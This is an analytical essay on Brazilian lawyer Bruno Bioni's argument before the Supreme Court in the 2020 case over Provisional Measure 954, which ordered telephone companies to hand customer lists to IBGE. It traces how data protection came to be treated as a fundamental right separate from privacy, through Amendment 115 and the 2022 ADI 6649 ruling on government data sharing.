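# Bruno Bioni on data protection as a fundamental right and what it requires of AI systems

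## The 2020 census data case and Bioni's part in it

Bruno Bioni is a Brazilian lawyer and researcher in data protection, the law on how governments and companies may collect and use information about people. He holds a master's degree and a doctorate from the University of São Paulo and is the founding director of Data Privacy Brasil, a non-governmental organisation that runs a training school and a research association. His 2019 book on data protection examines what consent can do for a person and where it stops being enough. According to *A (in)constitucionalidade da Medida Provisória nº 954/2020 no julgamento da ADI 6387* (Furtado and Bezerra, 2023), the book argues that Brazil had made individual control over personal data its legal standard as early as 2014, when its internet statute gave users rights of consent, information and deletion. He took part in the debates that produced Brazil's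 General Data Protection Law (LGPD) of 2018, joined the advisory council of the national data protection authority (ANPD) in August 2021, and later sat on the Senate's commission of jurists that drafted the basis of the country's AI bill.

In May 2020 Bioni spoke before Brazil's Supreme Court for the first time. The case was about a list of telephone customers and had nothing to do with artificial intelligence. He asked the justices to recognise that the Constitution protects personal data through a right separate from the right to privacy. Congress added such a right to the constitutional text in February 2022.

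### The legal background

The Supreme Court (Supremo Tribunal Federal, or STF) is Brazil's highest court. Its eleven justices, whom the President appoints, decide whether laws comply with the Constitution. Most disputes reach them slowly, through lower courts. In a direct action of unconstitutionality (ADI, in its Portuguese initials), the plaintiff challenges the law itself and files directly at the Supreme Court, without needing an injured client or an earlier judgment. Only a short list of bodies may file one, including the federal council of the bar association and political parties with seats in Congress. In *A Landmark Ruling in Brazil*, written soon after the census data ruling, Bioni and Renato Leite Monteiro, another founder of Data Privacy Brasil, say that the result of an ADI binds all three branches of government and private organisations throughout the country.

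A final judgment can take years, so the Court may suspend a law in the meantime if the challenge looks plausible and waiting would be dangerous. In urgent cases the rapporteur, the justice in charge of the file, can order the suspension alone. The full Court then confirms or reverses the order.

The law challenged in 2020 was a provisional measure, an act that the President issues alone in matters of relevance and urgency. It has the force of law from the day of publication, but Congress must approve it to make it permanent. It runs for 60 days and is automatically extended once, for another 60, if Congress has not finished voting, according to Contatos Assessoria Política's *Calendário de Medidas Provisórias pendentes de apreciação no Congresso Nacional*.

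At the time of the ruling, in May 2020, Brazil had neither a general data protection statute in force nor a working regulator. Congress had passed the LGPD in August 2018 with an 18-month adaptation period, later extended to 24 months, so the law was due to take effect in August 2020. On 29 April 2020, eight days before the ruling, President Jair Bolsonaro postponed it to 3 May 2021 through a clause in the Presidência da República's *Medida Provisória nº 959, de 29 de abril de 2020* (2020), an act mostly about emergency wage benefits. That act was provisional and could lapse, and a separate bill on the timing of penalties was waiting for the President's signature. Bioni and Monteiro wrote that the country might not learn until July when the LGPD would take effect. (The Senate set the postponement aside in August, and most of the law took effect on 18 September 2020, with penalties following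 in August 2021.) The articles creating the regulator, the ANPD, had been in force since December 2018, but the government had not set it up.

### Provisional Measure 954

The Brazilian Institute of Geography and Statistics (IBGE) is the federal statistics agency. Its largest regular household operation is a rolling survey called PNAD Contínua, which covers work, income, education, housing and much else, and from which Brazil gets its unemployment rate. Bioni and Monteiro loosely call it a census, and the label has stuck to the case, but it is a sample survey. Data Privacy Brasil, in its written brief to the Court, put the sample at more than 200,000 households a quarter, citing the government's own statement of reasons. (Bioni and Monteiro's article has 70,000.)

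Interviewers had always gone to people's homes, but the pandemic stopped them, so IBGE decided to switch to the telephone. It asked the economy minister for a provisional measure requiring telephone companies to supply their subscribers' details, according to Columbia Global Freedom of Expression's *Federal Council of the Brazilian Bar Association v. President Bolsonaro* (2021). Bolsonaro issued Provisional Measure 954 on 17 April 2020.

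*Medida Provisória nº 954, de 17 de abril de 2020* (2020) required fixed-line and mobile companies to give IBGE, in electronic form, the names, telephone numbers and addresses of all their customers, both people and firms. IBGE's president had three days to consult Anatel, the telecommunications regulator, and set the procedure. The companies then had seven days to deliver the data.

The measure contained safeguards that summaries of the case tend to omit. The data were to stay secret. IBGE could use them only to conduct remote interviews for official household statistics, and could not pass them to any company or other public body. Nobody could use them as evidence in administrative, tax or court proceedings. IBGE had to announce on its website when it had used the data and publish a data protection impact report of the kind the LGPD describes. It had to delete the data when the health emergency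 ended, with 30 extra days if it needed to finish work in progress.

### The lawsuits and the government's defence

On Monday, 20 April, the federal council of the bar association filed ADI 6387, and three parties, the PSDB, the PSB and PSOL, filed their own actions. The Communist Party of Brazil filed a fifth two days later. The Court joined all five under the bar's case and assigned them to Justice Rosa Weber as rapporteur.

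The bar's petition already contained much of what later made the case famous. In it, the bar invoked a fundamental right to data protection, cited the German Constitutional Court's 1983 judgment on the West German census, and argued that because of computers, no data was insignificant any longer. It also made the narrower argument that a sample survey does not need everybody's details. According to the bar, the companies would hand over the records of 226 million consumers on 27 April. That is more than the population of Brazil, so the figure presumably counts telephone lines.

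By 22 April, before the Court had ruled, IBGE was sending letters to the companies demanding the data. The next day the bar association went back to Weber and warned that an order might soon come too late.

The Attorney General's office, which defends federal acts, argued for keeping the measure. It said that distancing rules had made home interviews impossible just when ministers most needed to know how many people had lost their work. Without the survey, it argued, the state could not design sound health, welfare or economic policy, so suspending the measure would also be dangerous. It said that IBGE needed access to a larger pool of telephone records to draw a faithful sample, and needed addresses to pick respondents region by region. It also cited an earlier Supreme Court ruling, ADI 2859, to argue that transferring data between holders bound by the same duty of secrecy does not breach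 secrecy.

IBGE made the same point about transferred secrecy and added that names, numbers and addresses used to be printed in the telephone book. It could also cite a 1968 statute that obliges everyone in Brazil to answer its requests for information and, in return, forbids any use of the answers outside statistics. Moreira (2022) thinks the Court decided correctly, but sets out the arguments for sharing at length in *Proteção de dados e Administração Pública* and notes that IBGE's confidentiality committee dated from 2001. Anatel also supported the sharing, though its board voted unanimously that the transfer should respect the principles of the LGPD, which was not yet in force.

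The Prosecutor General, who gives an independent opinion in such cases, sided with the government on 2 May. He argued that the constitutional guarantee of secrecy protects communications, and that the measure did not involve listening to calls or reading messages. He also found the measure suitable, necessary and proportionate in a pandemic.

These arguments justify the purpose of the data sharing better than its scale. Interviewers who had only an address could not reach a household in a lockdown, and IBGE had a long-standing legal duty to keep the data it collected confidential. But contacting some 200,000 households, or even several times that many to allow for people who do not answer, does not obviously require the telephone numbers of every operator's entire customer base. The Attorney General replied that a larger pool makes a better sample. That may be true, but it does not explain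 why the companies could not have drawn the sample themselves or supplied only the records that matched it.

### Weber's order, the hearing and the vote

Weber suspended the measure on 24 April, one week after its publication, and ordered IBGE to make no further requests and to withdraw those it had already sent. According to Furtado and Bezerra's summary of the case file, she found that the measure did not define what statistics IBGE would produce or why it needed these data for them, and that it described no technical or administrative means of preventing leaks. She added that it would be hard to hold anyone liable for a leak because the LGPD was not yet in force. The matter was urgent because IBGE had already written to the companies.

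Only after this, on 29 April, did Data Privacy Brasil apply to join the case as amicus curiae, a body that is not a party but may present arguments. Weber admitted it the next day. Bioni, Rafael Zanatta and Mariana Rielli signed its brief, which reached the Court on 5 May. The measure was already frozen by then, but Bioni could still influence whether the full Court would keep it frozen, and on what grounds.

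The hearing opened on 6 May by video link, three weeks after the Court's first remote full session, according to the Brazilian Federal Supreme Court's *Case Law Compilation* (2021). Bioni began by apologising for not wearing a robe, since the pandemic had kept him from buying one. According to the English text of his speech, Data Privacy Brasil's *Oral Statement* (2020), he first addressed which right was at stake, disagreeing with the Prosecutor General, the Attorney General and some of the plaintiffs, all of whom had argued in terms of secrecy. He then argued that the measure interfered excessively with that right. He granted that its drafters had tried to include safeguards, but called the effort insufficient and asked who would supervise even good safeguards while the ANPD did not exist.

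On 7 May the Court confirmed Weber's order by ten votes to one. Alexandre de Moraes, Luís Roberto Barroso, Gilmar Mendes, Celso de Mello, Edson Fachin, Luiz Fux, Ricardo Lewandowski, Cármen Lúcia and Dias Toffoli voted with her. On telephone books, Cármen Lúcia said that the world in which such lists circulated without much risk no longer exists. Barroso also objected that a transfer on this scale should have followed a public debate on whether it was necessary and urgent.

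Marco Aurélio Mello dissented, holding that Congress should examine the measure first. Furtado and Bezerra report nothing more of his vote, but his reasoning was probably that the Constitution already gives elected legislators a quick check on provisional measures. Bolsonaro had sent the text to Congress on the day he signed it, so a court that stepped in during the first week might be deciding something Congress was about to settle. However, the companies were days away from delivering the data, while Congress had up to 120 days to vote. If Congress had rejected the measure in July, IBGE could have deleted its copy, but nobody could have undone a leak that had happened by then.

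In September 2020, IBGE published its survey for April to June without using the customer lists. Furtado and Bezerra take this as proof that the agency never needed the lists. But it shows only that IBGE could produce the survey by other means, and doesn't settle the Attorney General's claim about the quality of the sample.

### An interim ruling

The Court suspended Provisional Measure 954 but did not strike it down. In the vote of 7 May, the justices confirmed an interim order, which requires a plausible claim and a danger in delay, and a final judgment was supposed to follow. Moreira mistakenly calls the vote a judgment on the merits that suspended the measure for good. Five years later, a guide to rulings on press freedom and related matters from the National Council of Justice, the judiciary's administrative body, still listed the case as "ADI 6.387 MC-Ref", the Court's code for an interim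 order that the full bench has confirmed (CNJ, 2025).

A final judgment was unlikely. Congress never converted the measure into law, and its 120 days ran out in mid-August 2020. It had been operative for one week. When a provisional measure lapses, the Supremo Tribunal Federal's practice is to close the case without deciding it. Fux did so in an action against a 2019 measure on trade union dues, because that measure had never become law. Under that practice, the five actions of 2020 would have ended the same way.

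Ten of eleven justices agreed, and several gave long reasons, so the 2020 ruling is good evidence of how the Court then understood personal data. It is weaker authority for any exact statement of the right to data protection. Bioni and Monteiro waver on whether the ruling recognised an autonomous right. They open their article by saying that the ruling describes data protection as one, but a few lines later they say that its reasoning "paves the way" for recognising one. Furtado and Bezerra also call the case a landmark for data protection, but they summarise the holding in older terms, as a violation of intimacy, private life and the secrecy of data.

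## Why data protection is a right separate from privacy

Bioni argues that the Constitution protects personal data because they are about a person, whether or not they are secret. A telephone number that its owner has given to two hundred people is not secret, so a right to secrecy gives the owner little help when the state wants a copy. But the number still identifies its owner, and whoever holds it can combine it with other records to build a profile. Bioni considers this enough to require the state to justify taking the number and to put some precautions in place first.

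Much of his speech to the Court, in Data Privacy Brasil's English text, is about this distinction. People develop, he told the justices, by letting information about themselves circulate, and a right that only encouraged isolation would protect the wrong thing. The written brief from Data Privacy Brasil (2020) puts the same contrast in terms of liberty. Privacy in the classical sense is a negative liberty, a power to keep others out. Data protection is a positive one: the data may move, but only with guarantees about how. (Bioni had two co-signatories, so the brief's wording is not his alone.)

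### Secrecy in the Court's earlier cases

The justices had usually looked at whether information was confidential. Bioni and Monteiro give two examples. In RE 601314, the Court allowed the federal tax authority to obtain financial data from banks without a court order. It reasoned that the data would stay confidential, because only tax officials with strict duties of secrecy would see them, and that the data did not reveal intimate matters such as religion or family relationships. In RE 1055941, the Court used the same reasoning to give prosecutors similar access.

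This reasoning has some merit, because a bank that passes a customer's balance to an official bound to secrecy doesn't reveal it to neighbours or newspapers. But it leaves out what the official then does with the balance, such as opening an investigation. By the same reasoning, the government should have won the census data case, since IBGE also had a duty of secrecy and requested only names, phone numbers and addresses.

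Oddly, the brief supports its argument by citing RE 601314, a case the tax authority won. Bioni and his colleagues adopt Justice Edson Fachin's description in that case of the right to intimacy as protection against undue interference by third parties, but they do not mention the outcome.

### Three provisions of Article 5

Article 5 of the Constitution lists individual rights, but in 2020 it did not name a right to data protection, so Bioni had to derive one from provisions written for other purposes. He told the Court that it could rely on any of three such provisions, alone or in combination.

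Item X makes people's intimacy, private life, honour and image inviolable. Bioni explains the grouping by saying that all four are attributes of personality, which make up who someone is and how others see them. They are not all secret. Anyone in a public square can see a person's face, and a model who sells her image to an advertiser still has a right to it. So item X must protect more than what people hide. If it protects attributes of the person, hidden or not, and a name and an address are such attributes, then it protects personal data.

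The last step of the argument is the weakest. The drafters of the 1988 Constitution named image but not data, so to extend protection from a person's face to their postal address, Bioni needs the further premise that databases now shape how others judge people. In a passage from his 2019 book, quoted in the brief, he argues that sorting people by their data affects their opportunities, from the contracts they can sign to the information they can reach. That is a plausible account of how things have changed since 1988, but to accept the argument, the justices would have to update the text as well as interpret it.

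Habeas data, in item LXXII, is a court remedy that lets people find out what information about them is held in government databases and others of a public character, and have errors corrected. Bioni and Monteiro trace it to the dictatorship, when the government kept secret files on citizens and used them for repression. The provision covers information about the claimant, whether or not it is confidential. Bioni argues that the remedy implies an underlying right, because people would have no claim to inspect and correct their records unless they had a protected interest in how others record them.

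He had a precedent for this in RE 673707, where Justice Luiz Fux read habeas data to cover anything that relates to the claimant, directly or indirectly, and Justice Gilmar Mendes added that this amounted to a substantive right to data protection. Laura Schertel Mendes, a law professor the brief cites throughout, calls habeas data and informational self-determination (a person's control over their own data) two sides of the same coin.

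Habeas data is probably his best textual evidence, because it is the only one of the three provisions that deals with records. But a right to see and correct a file does not obviously include a right to stop the file from being shared, and Provisional Measure 954 did not take habeas data away from anyone.

Item LIV, the due process clause, forbids the state to deprive anyone of liberty or property without due process of law. It does not mention data, and Brazilian lawyers mostly associate it with fair trials. Bioni argued that merely processing data linked to a person can put that person's liberties at risk, even when the data look trivial, so the state's use of the data is an interference that requires guarantees. The brief takes this wider reading of the clause from American debates of the early 1970s.

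Bioni derives the right to data protection largely from the privacy clause, so it is not obviously separate from privacy. The abstract of *Caso* (Bioni, Zanatta and Rielli, 2021), the version of the brief published in a law journal, calls data protection autonomous from privacy, but the brief itself is less definite. It describes the right as protecting a private sphere, understood broadly enough to include every attribute of the person. Its argument from item X separates data protection well from secrecy, but Bioni has to rely on habeas data and due process to separate it from privacy.

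### The trap in item XII

Bioni called it a conceptual trap to argue the case under item XII, as the government's lawyers and some of the plaintiffs did. Item XII protects the secrecy of correspondence and of telegraphic, data and telephone communications. It looks like the natural basis for the right because it contains the word "data".

Plaintiffs who relied on item XII were making their weakest argument, since the Prosecutor General had only to reply that nobody would be listening to calls. One reason is that the Court had read the item narrowly. Ody and Cunha (2021), in *A construção jurisprudencial de um direito fundamental de proteção de dados*, note that in 2006 the Court held that item XII protects the communication of data and not the data themselves. On that reading, the item covers the interception of an email but not a list of subscribers on a company's server. The theory comes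 from the jurist Tércio Sampaio Ferraz Junior. Data Privacy Brasil attached to its brief a note by two University of São Paulo scholars, Rafael Mafei and Paula Ponce, on why the theory did not fit the case.

Winning under item XII would also have had a drawback. The Court would have had to treat a list of telephone customers as confidential, and people on the next list would have had no protection if that list was plainly public. A table in the brief compares the two items. Item XII covers only data in a communication, even when they concern no one in particular, and its protection is "static" because it depends on where the information came from. Item X covers any personal data, and its protection is "dynamic" because it depends on whether someone later uses the information against the person. Bioni and his colleagues also corrected Justice Rosa Weber, who had referred to the secrecy of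 private life in her order suspending the measure, by writing that more than that was at stake.

### How the argument fares on its examples

The Prosecutor General called names, numbers and addresses "merely identifying" data, and IBGE had compared them to telephone-book entries. Justice Cármen Lúcia answered that the days of such lists were over. Mendes and Fonseca (2020), in *STF reconhece direito fundamental à proteção de dados*, quote her as adding that no data are insignificant. A reader could do little with a printed directory except search it by name, but anyone with an electronic file of 200 million entries can sort it, copy it and match it against other files. The brief gives the example of WhatsApp, which identifies users by telephone number, so someone who follows open groups can build profiles of voters. Mafei and Ponce add that a name alone can suggest a person's ethnic origin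 or religion.

The directory supports Bioni's argument most clearly, because its data were public and a new use of them could still do harm. But if no data are insignificant, every clerk who writes down a name interferes with a fundamental right. Bioni accepts something close to this and relies on the proportionality test to separate harmless uses from dangerous ones.

His first example was wartime Amsterdam. He told the Court that the Nazis found it easy to persecute the city's Jews because municipal planners had collected unnecessary data, from which religion could be inferred even though the records did not state it. In fact, Dutch municipal registers did record religious denomination, and in 1941 the occupiers also ordered Jews to register separately. The example therefore shows the danger of using data for a new purpose rather than the danger of drawing inferences from harmless data.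 Residents had openly told the town hall their religion for ordinary administration, and the occupiers then used that information to find them. A duty of official secrecy would have given residents little protection once the officials answered to the occupiers.

Cambridge Analytica was a British political consultancy that obtained Facebook data through a personality quiz. Bioni said that elections were manipulated this way, though no one has shown that they were. He most emphasized the friends of the people who took the quiz, whose names the firm could also learn. Fux also cited the case, as evidence that the misuse of data can damage a democracy. The case is weaker evidence that data protection is a separate right, because the friends had not made their profiles available to a consultancy and an ordinary right to privacy could cover them. It does show that one person's consent can expose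 many others, so individual control cannot be the whole of data protection.

Bioni asked the justices to follow the German Constitutional Court, which in 1983 recognized a right to informational self-determination, the power to decide when and within what limits to disclose one's personal data. The West German parliament had ordered a census with compulsory answers, which led to boycotts, references to Orwell, and more than 500 constitutional complaints. The court derived the new right from a general right of personality, which German judges had already derived from the constitution's articles on human dignity and free development.

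The judges ruled this way because computers can combine trivial facts into a portrait of someone who cannot check it. Earlier German cases had graded protection by spheres, with the intimate sphere the best protected, but these judges looked at how data could be used instead of what type it was. They added that people who expect the authorities to record their attendance at a political meeting may stay away, which harms democracy as well as the individual.

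The German court found only part of the census law unconstitutional, although Bioni said in his speech that it had rejected the law for lacking safeguards. According to Ody and Cunha, the judges upheld most of the law, including the compulsory questions, and struck down provisions for sharing data that still identified individuals. Germany went on to hold its census in 1987. The judges also said that no one can demand a strict and concrete purpose for data collected for statistics, a point Brazil's government could have used to defend its own measure. That measure also kept the data inside IBGE, whereas the German court objected to data being shared.

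Another difference between the cases, though, helps Bioni. As Ody and Cunha point out, the answers collected in the German case were themselves the statistical data. IBGE wanted contact details, which customers had given to telephone companies for other reasons, to carry out a survey. Latitude for statistics does not obviously extend to a contact list. Overall, the German judgment strongly supports Bioni's principle but gives much weaker support to the result he wanted.

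### What the justices wrote

Ten justices voted to suspend the measure, but only two wrote that the Constitution contains an autonomous right to data protection. Ody and Cunha reviewed the 161 pages of opinions and found the following.

| Justices | Basis of the vote |
|---|---|
| Weber, Cármen Lúcia, Moraes, Barroso | Rights already in the text, such as privacy and the secrecy of data, read broadly |
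| Lewandowski, Edson Fachin | Informational self-determination, named among other rights and not developed |
| Fux, Gilmar Mendes | An autonomous right to data protection |
| Celso de Mello, Toffoli | Weber's reasons, with none added |
| Marco Aurélio (dissenting) | Sharing telephone numbers violates no fundamental right |

Fux and Gilmar Mendes derived the right from human dignity, item X and habeas data, read together. The brief contains the same combination and treats due process separately. Laura Schertel Mendes had already published the combination in the legal press on 23 April, two weeks before the hearing, so the justices did not necessarily take it from Bioni. Bioni and Monteiro report that Justice Mendes also drew on due process.

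Alexandre de Moraes treated the case as a question about the scope of data secrecy, which Bioni had warned against, but he still voted to suspend. Ody and Cunha observe that names and telephone numbers are not secret, so Moraes had to stretch item XII to cover them.

Bioni and Monteiro write that the ruling "paves the way" for the right, which is closer to what the opinions contain than other writers' claims that the Court recognised it. Mendes and Fonseca say in their title that the Court recognised the right, but in the text they place the recognition in the reasoning of several votes. They wrote before the opinions were published, working partly from the video of the session. Zulmar Fachin, a law professor and not the justice, credits the full Court with affirming the right by ten votes to one in *O direito fundamental à proteção de dados pessoais* (2022), but he conflates the vote on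 the measure with the reasons for it. In ADI 6649, a later case at the Supremo Tribunal Federal (2022), Justice Mendes also wrote that the Court had recognised an autonomous right in 2020, but he was one of the two justices who had said so at the time.

### Whether a new right was needed

Weber's opinion is also the best argument that Brazil did not need a separate right. She held that the content of privacy changes with society and technology, and that names, numbers and addresses already fall under the clauses on liberty, privacy and the free development of personality. Ody and Cunha call this approach much less controversial than announcing a new right. If an updated right to privacy gives the same result, data protection may be only a new name for it.

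The earlier cases are the main reason to doubt that. If the right at stake is privacy, a government lawyer can argue that nobody loses privacy when data pass between officials bound to secrecy. The Court had accepted this argument for both the tax authority and prosecutors. A separate right to data protection requires a justification for the transfer itself. Justice Mendes concluded that legislators must also create institutions and procedures that protect people's data, besides justifying each interference. Mendes and Fonseca want the right to apply between private parties as well.

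Judges could derive all of this from privacy if they took Weber's version of it seriously, but they would have to explain away their own precedents each time. The advantage of a separate right is therefore more practical than conceptual. Ody and Cunha praise Weber's caution but reach a similar conclusion, that broad readings of privacy and secrecy are not enough.

They also doubt that judges should have created the right in this way, on the basis of two opinions in an interim ruling. Zulmar Fachin replies that an amendment is the proper way to add a right to the Constitution, but that the Court may recognise one in exceptional cases. Article 5 partly supports him, because it leaves its list of rights open to others that follow from the Constitution's principles.

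Justice Mendes denied that he was inventing anything. He pointed to two decades of change in the idea of privacy and to the statutes Congress had passed, above all the LGPD. This argument is awkward because if ordinary statutes can change what a constitutional right means, Congress can amend the Constitution by an ordinary majority. The German example also helps less than Bioni suggested, because German judges already had a general right of personality that they could extend to new dangers, and Ody and Cunha find no such open clause in Brazil.

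Bioni asked the justices to "extract" a new right from the text, which suggests something between finding a right and creating one. They would have had three provisions and an open list to base it on. But the views of two of the eleven justices do not establish the Court's position.

### Amendment 115

Congress was already considering PEC 17/2019, a proposal by Senator Eduardo Gomes to add the right to the Constitution. By the time of the ruling, the Senate and a special committee of the Chamber of Deputies had both approved it unanimously. Bioni and Monteiro thought in 2020 that political unrest might delay it. They wrote that it needed two-thirds of the Chamber, but the Constitution requires three-fifths, in two rounds of voting. Congress promulgated the proposal as Amendment 115 on 10 February 2022.

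*Emenda Constitucional nº 115, de 10 de fevereiro de 2022* (Câmara dos Deputados e Senado Federal, 2022) adds item LXXIX to Article 5, which guarantees, "under the terms of the law", "the protection of personal data, including in digital media". The amendment also gives the federal government the task of organising and supervising data protection, and the exclusive power to legislate on it.

Data Privacy Brasil asked that the Constitution also require an independent data protection authority. According to its brief, the Chamber's special committee accepted this, but the final text does not include it. Item LXXIX contains none of the requirements in the European Union's Charter of Fundamental Rights, which the brief quotes as a model: fair processing for specified purposes, a basis in consent or law, access and correction, and an independent authority.

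It makes more sense to read the phrase "under the terms of the law" as leaving the details of the right to statute, with the statute open to challenge, than as letting Congress decide what the right is. Zulmar Fachin notes that provisions defining fundamental rights apply immediately, without waiting for a statute. Letting Congress decide would also leave people unprotected against acts like Provisional Measure 954, which itself had the force of law. Laura Schertel Mendes had already argued in 2018, in a passage that Ody and Cunha quote, that a legal basis for using data limits abuse only if judges can test that basis against a fundamental right.

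The Constitution forbids amendments that tend to abolish individual rights. Brazilian scholars disagree about whether this also protects rights that Congress added, since one Congress would then bind all later ones. The argument of 2020 still matters for this dispute. Sarlet writes in *O Direito Fundamental à Proteção de Dados Pessoais na Constituição Federal Brasileira* that scholars and the Court had accepted data protection as an implicit right even when the text did not mention it. If that is correct, Congress could not have abolished the right even before adding it to the text, but its protection is less certain if it dates from 2022.

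If the right already existed, the amendment can look symbolic, but it also gave the federal government exclusive power to legislate on data protection. Zulmar Fachin calls the amendment irrelevant to the right's existence and says that it only adds formal constitutional status, though he lists benefits that include greater force over public bodies and private power, and more specific content. That specific content is hard to find in so short a provision. In a November 2023 draft opinion at the Supremo Tribunal Federal (2023), Justice Mendes conceded that the amendment had not yet had its proper effect on ordinary legislation, but he used the new federal power to rethink the premises of the case before him.

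Few of Bioni's comments on the amendment since its adoption are easy to find, but the amendment gave him what he had asked the Court for. In 2020 he had to persuade eleven justices that the right existed, whereas a lawyer who brings the same case today can cite item LXXIX and begin by arguing what the right requires.

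## The safeguards that the right requires

Bioni told the Supreme Court that recognising a right to data protection was "not against governments". Officials could still use personal data, and the right would govern how they did it. In Data Privacy Brasil's text of the speech, he argued that processing data about a person always interferes with that person, because others increasingly judge people by what a database contains. He said the interference is lawful only if it is proportionate, meaning it serves a legitimate purpose and goes no further than that purpose needs, and that this requires both safeguards and someone to check that officials follow them.

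Bioni argued that safeguards also help the state, which loses access to data once people stop trusting it. In the written brief from Data Privacy Brasil, he and his co-authors take this point from a committee on automated records that worked within the American welfare department from 1972. The committee treated the cost of safeguards partly as insurance, since the government would get the full benefit of its databases only if the public did not turn against them. Trust is particularly important to a statistics agency because its surveys depend on people answering the telephone and responding truthfully.

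### Informational due process

Informational due process extends the constitutional guarantee of due process to the state's use of data about people. The state must have a stated purpose, take no more data than it needs, disclose what it is doing and be accountable to someone for it. Bioni and his co-authors write that the state may legitimately take the data if it meets these conditions.

Bioni and Monteiro report that Justice Gilmar Mendes quoted Julie Cohen, an American law professor, on informational due process when he voted in 2020. Arthur Miller, a Harvard professor of civil procedure who sat on the American committee, had used the phrase about four decades before Cohen wrote. The brief quotes him as saying that nobody had yet written the chapter on informational due process. Governments had far more computing power by Cohen's time. In *What Privacy Is For*, which the brief also quotes,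 she argues that due process may limit how finely officials tailor their decisions to individuals. They might want to match a disability benefit to someone's exact level of need, or to watch in real time what food people on Medicaid, the American public health scheme for the poor, are buying. Her examples are useful to Bioni because she would object even if the data were accurate and the aims worthwhile.

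Bioni and his co-authors mostly use the term for limits on what the state may do with data. Sarlet and Sales Sarlet (2022), in *Separação informacional de poderes no direito constitucional brasileiro*, put more weight on a fair hearing, including a full defence and the chance to contest the other side's case. Someone who loses a benefit because of a database error needs that hearing. A telephone customer in 2020 needed a limit on the transfer of her data to IBGE, and a hearing would have done little for her because IBGE was not deciding anything about her.

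Under a consent rule, using a person's data becomes lawful when they agree. Informational due process puts duties on whoever uses the data, whether or not the person agreed. This matters most for the state, which often cannot give people a choice. In *Ação Direta de Inconstitucionalidade 6.649 Distrito Federal*, his opinion in a 2022 case on government data sharing, Justice Mendes borrows two examples from the legal scholar Miriam Wimmer: people cannot withhold consent to stop the tax authority from processing their tax returns, and they cannot have a registry office delete their records. He adds that investigators could hardly ask suspects for permission.

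Consent is often a weak protection against companies too. Hermes and Leal, in *Proteção de dados pessoais e o devido processo informacional*, quote Sombra, who observes that people often consent under unequal conditions. He concludes that consent plays a smaller role the more one regards data protection as a right that people cannot sign away. The brief suggests at one point that the government was wrongly bypassing customers' consent, but Bioni and his co-authors never propose asking customers for it.

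### Barroso's three conditions

Article 5 of the Constitution does not list these safeguards, so the justices had to supply them. According to Bioni and Monteiro, Justice Luís Roberto Barroso called any use of personal data an interference with the person and set three conditions for it. Whoever uses the data must specify a clear and legitimate purpose, collect only what that purpose strictly requires, and adopt security measures that prevent third parties from accessing the data. Justice Luiz Fux gave a similar list and added a duty to prevent harm.

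Bioni and Monteiro write that no justice before Barroso had supported these principles so strongly as components of an autonomous constitutional right. That overstates his vote, since Ody and Cunha place him among the four justices who relied on rights already in the Constitution's text.

Barroso's conditions also differ from the proportionality test that constitutional courts usually apply, which normally ends by weighing the benefit of a measure against the damage to the right. His list, as Bioni and Monteiro report it, has no such step, so a measure could meet all three conditions and still do more harm than good. The list also leaves out the supervisor that Bioni had asked for.

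### The census measure in numbers

Provisional Measure 954 failed most clearly on the second condition, the minimum of data. Bioni's two figures for the sample, 200,000 households and 70,000, are probably both right. The brief quotes a filing by a University of Brasília internet policy laboratory, which took its figure of 211,344 households each quarter from IBGE. A third of that is 70,448, so the lower figure, from his article with Monteiro, is probably the sample for one month.

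Bioni also spoke of more than 230 million Brazilians, but the laboratory's figure is 230 million mobile lines. By that figure, the companies would have handed over nearly 1,100 records for every household in the quarterly sample. Even if IBGE had needed ten numbers to reach each household, about 2.1 million records would have been enough, less than 1% of the total.

According to the laboratory, IBGE draws its sample at random from a national list of 78 million addresses, so it lacked only the telephone numbers for the addresses it had chosen. Bioni suggested that the companies share a geographically representative part of their files. If IBGE had asked only for the numbers that matched the chosen addresses, the companies would have learned which households were in the survey, and out-of-date addresses would have left gaps. These problems could justify asking for several times as many numbers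 as the sample required, but not a thousand times as many.

### The other flaws

In their brief, Bioni and his co-authors also object that the measure did not explain how the survey would help to fight COVID-19. The objection is a little unfair, because the government's main aim was to keep producing statistics.

Their objection about purpose, which Weber had also raised, is better. The government named PNAD Contínua only in its statement of reasons, which has no legal force, and never explained how IBGE would use each type of data. Without a definite purpose, which is Barroso's first condition, nobody can test whether the data are necessary, which is his second.

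Weber had already criticised the lack of protection against leaks, and they add that the measure did not require IBGE to replace names with codes. IBGE could have filled this gap in the instruction it issued to carry out the measure, but it mostly repeated the measure's text and expressed a preference for existing formats and channels. Bioni told the justices that he could name nine more defects, including the lack of a data protection officer.

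Bioni and his co-authors were more worried about the missing regulator, and asked the Court to hold that the right itself requires one. If the Court had applied this argument strictly, it would have had to strike down far more than one measure, because Brazil had no working data protection regulator to supervise any public body in May 2020. The argument is more convincing as a reason for the state to move less data at once when supervision is weaker.

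### The 2022 judgment on data sharing

Two years later, the Court considered data that the government already held. Decree 10.046 of 2019 required federal bodies to share state information as broadly as possible, subject to the LGPD and other legal limits. It also created a unified register of citizens and a committee to set the terms of access. The bar association challenged the decree in ADI 6649. In a related action, ADPF 695, the Brazilian Socialist Party challenged the transfer of 76 million people's driving licence records to ABIN, the federal intelligence agency. The government revoked the authorisation for that transfer in June 2020, just before the Court was due to consider it. Justice Mendes, the rapporteur, kept the case open because officials could still read the decree as allowing such transfers.

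In an order that month, he tried to apply the full proportionality test to the transfer. The published notice did not give a specific purpose, so he could hardly judge whether the transfer was suitable and could not tell whether ABIN had a less intrusive option. He asked why ABIN needed the records of 76 million people at all, and he doubted that any legitimate intelligence purpose could justify sharing on that scale.

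Bioni was one of four lawyers for Data Privacy Brasil, which took part as amicus curiae. Mendes does not say in his opinion what the organisation asked for. He cites Bioni's 2019 book once, for the older idea of privacy as keeping parts of one's life out of public view. The judgment contains much of what Bioni had argued in 2020, but the opinion is poor evidence that Mendes took it from Bioni.

Mendes proposed to keep the decree and to fix how officials must read it, and a majority of the Court followed him in September 2022. He reasoned that striking it down might revive a 2016 decree under which federal bodies shared registration data automatically and without safeguards. His main conditions were these:

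- Federal bodies may share personal data only for a legitimate, specific and explicit purpose, and only as much as that purpose needs.
- They must publish what they share, on what legal basis and why.
- A body that wants access to the citizen register must prove that it needs the data. The committee must justify each addition to the register and keep a log of who uses it.
- Sharing for intelligence work requires a formal procedure, with written reasons that a court can review.
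- The state must compensate people for damage from unlawful processing, and can recover the money from officials at fault.

Mendes also found the committee's membership unconstitutional and gave the President 60 days to change it. All its members came from the federal executive, and nothing protected them from political pressure. The committee had already recommended a level of sharing that would let every federal body see people's names, addresses, identity numbers and marital status. Bioni had asked in 2020 who would supervise the safeguards. The Court required some independence in the body that sets them, although that body was not the ANPD.

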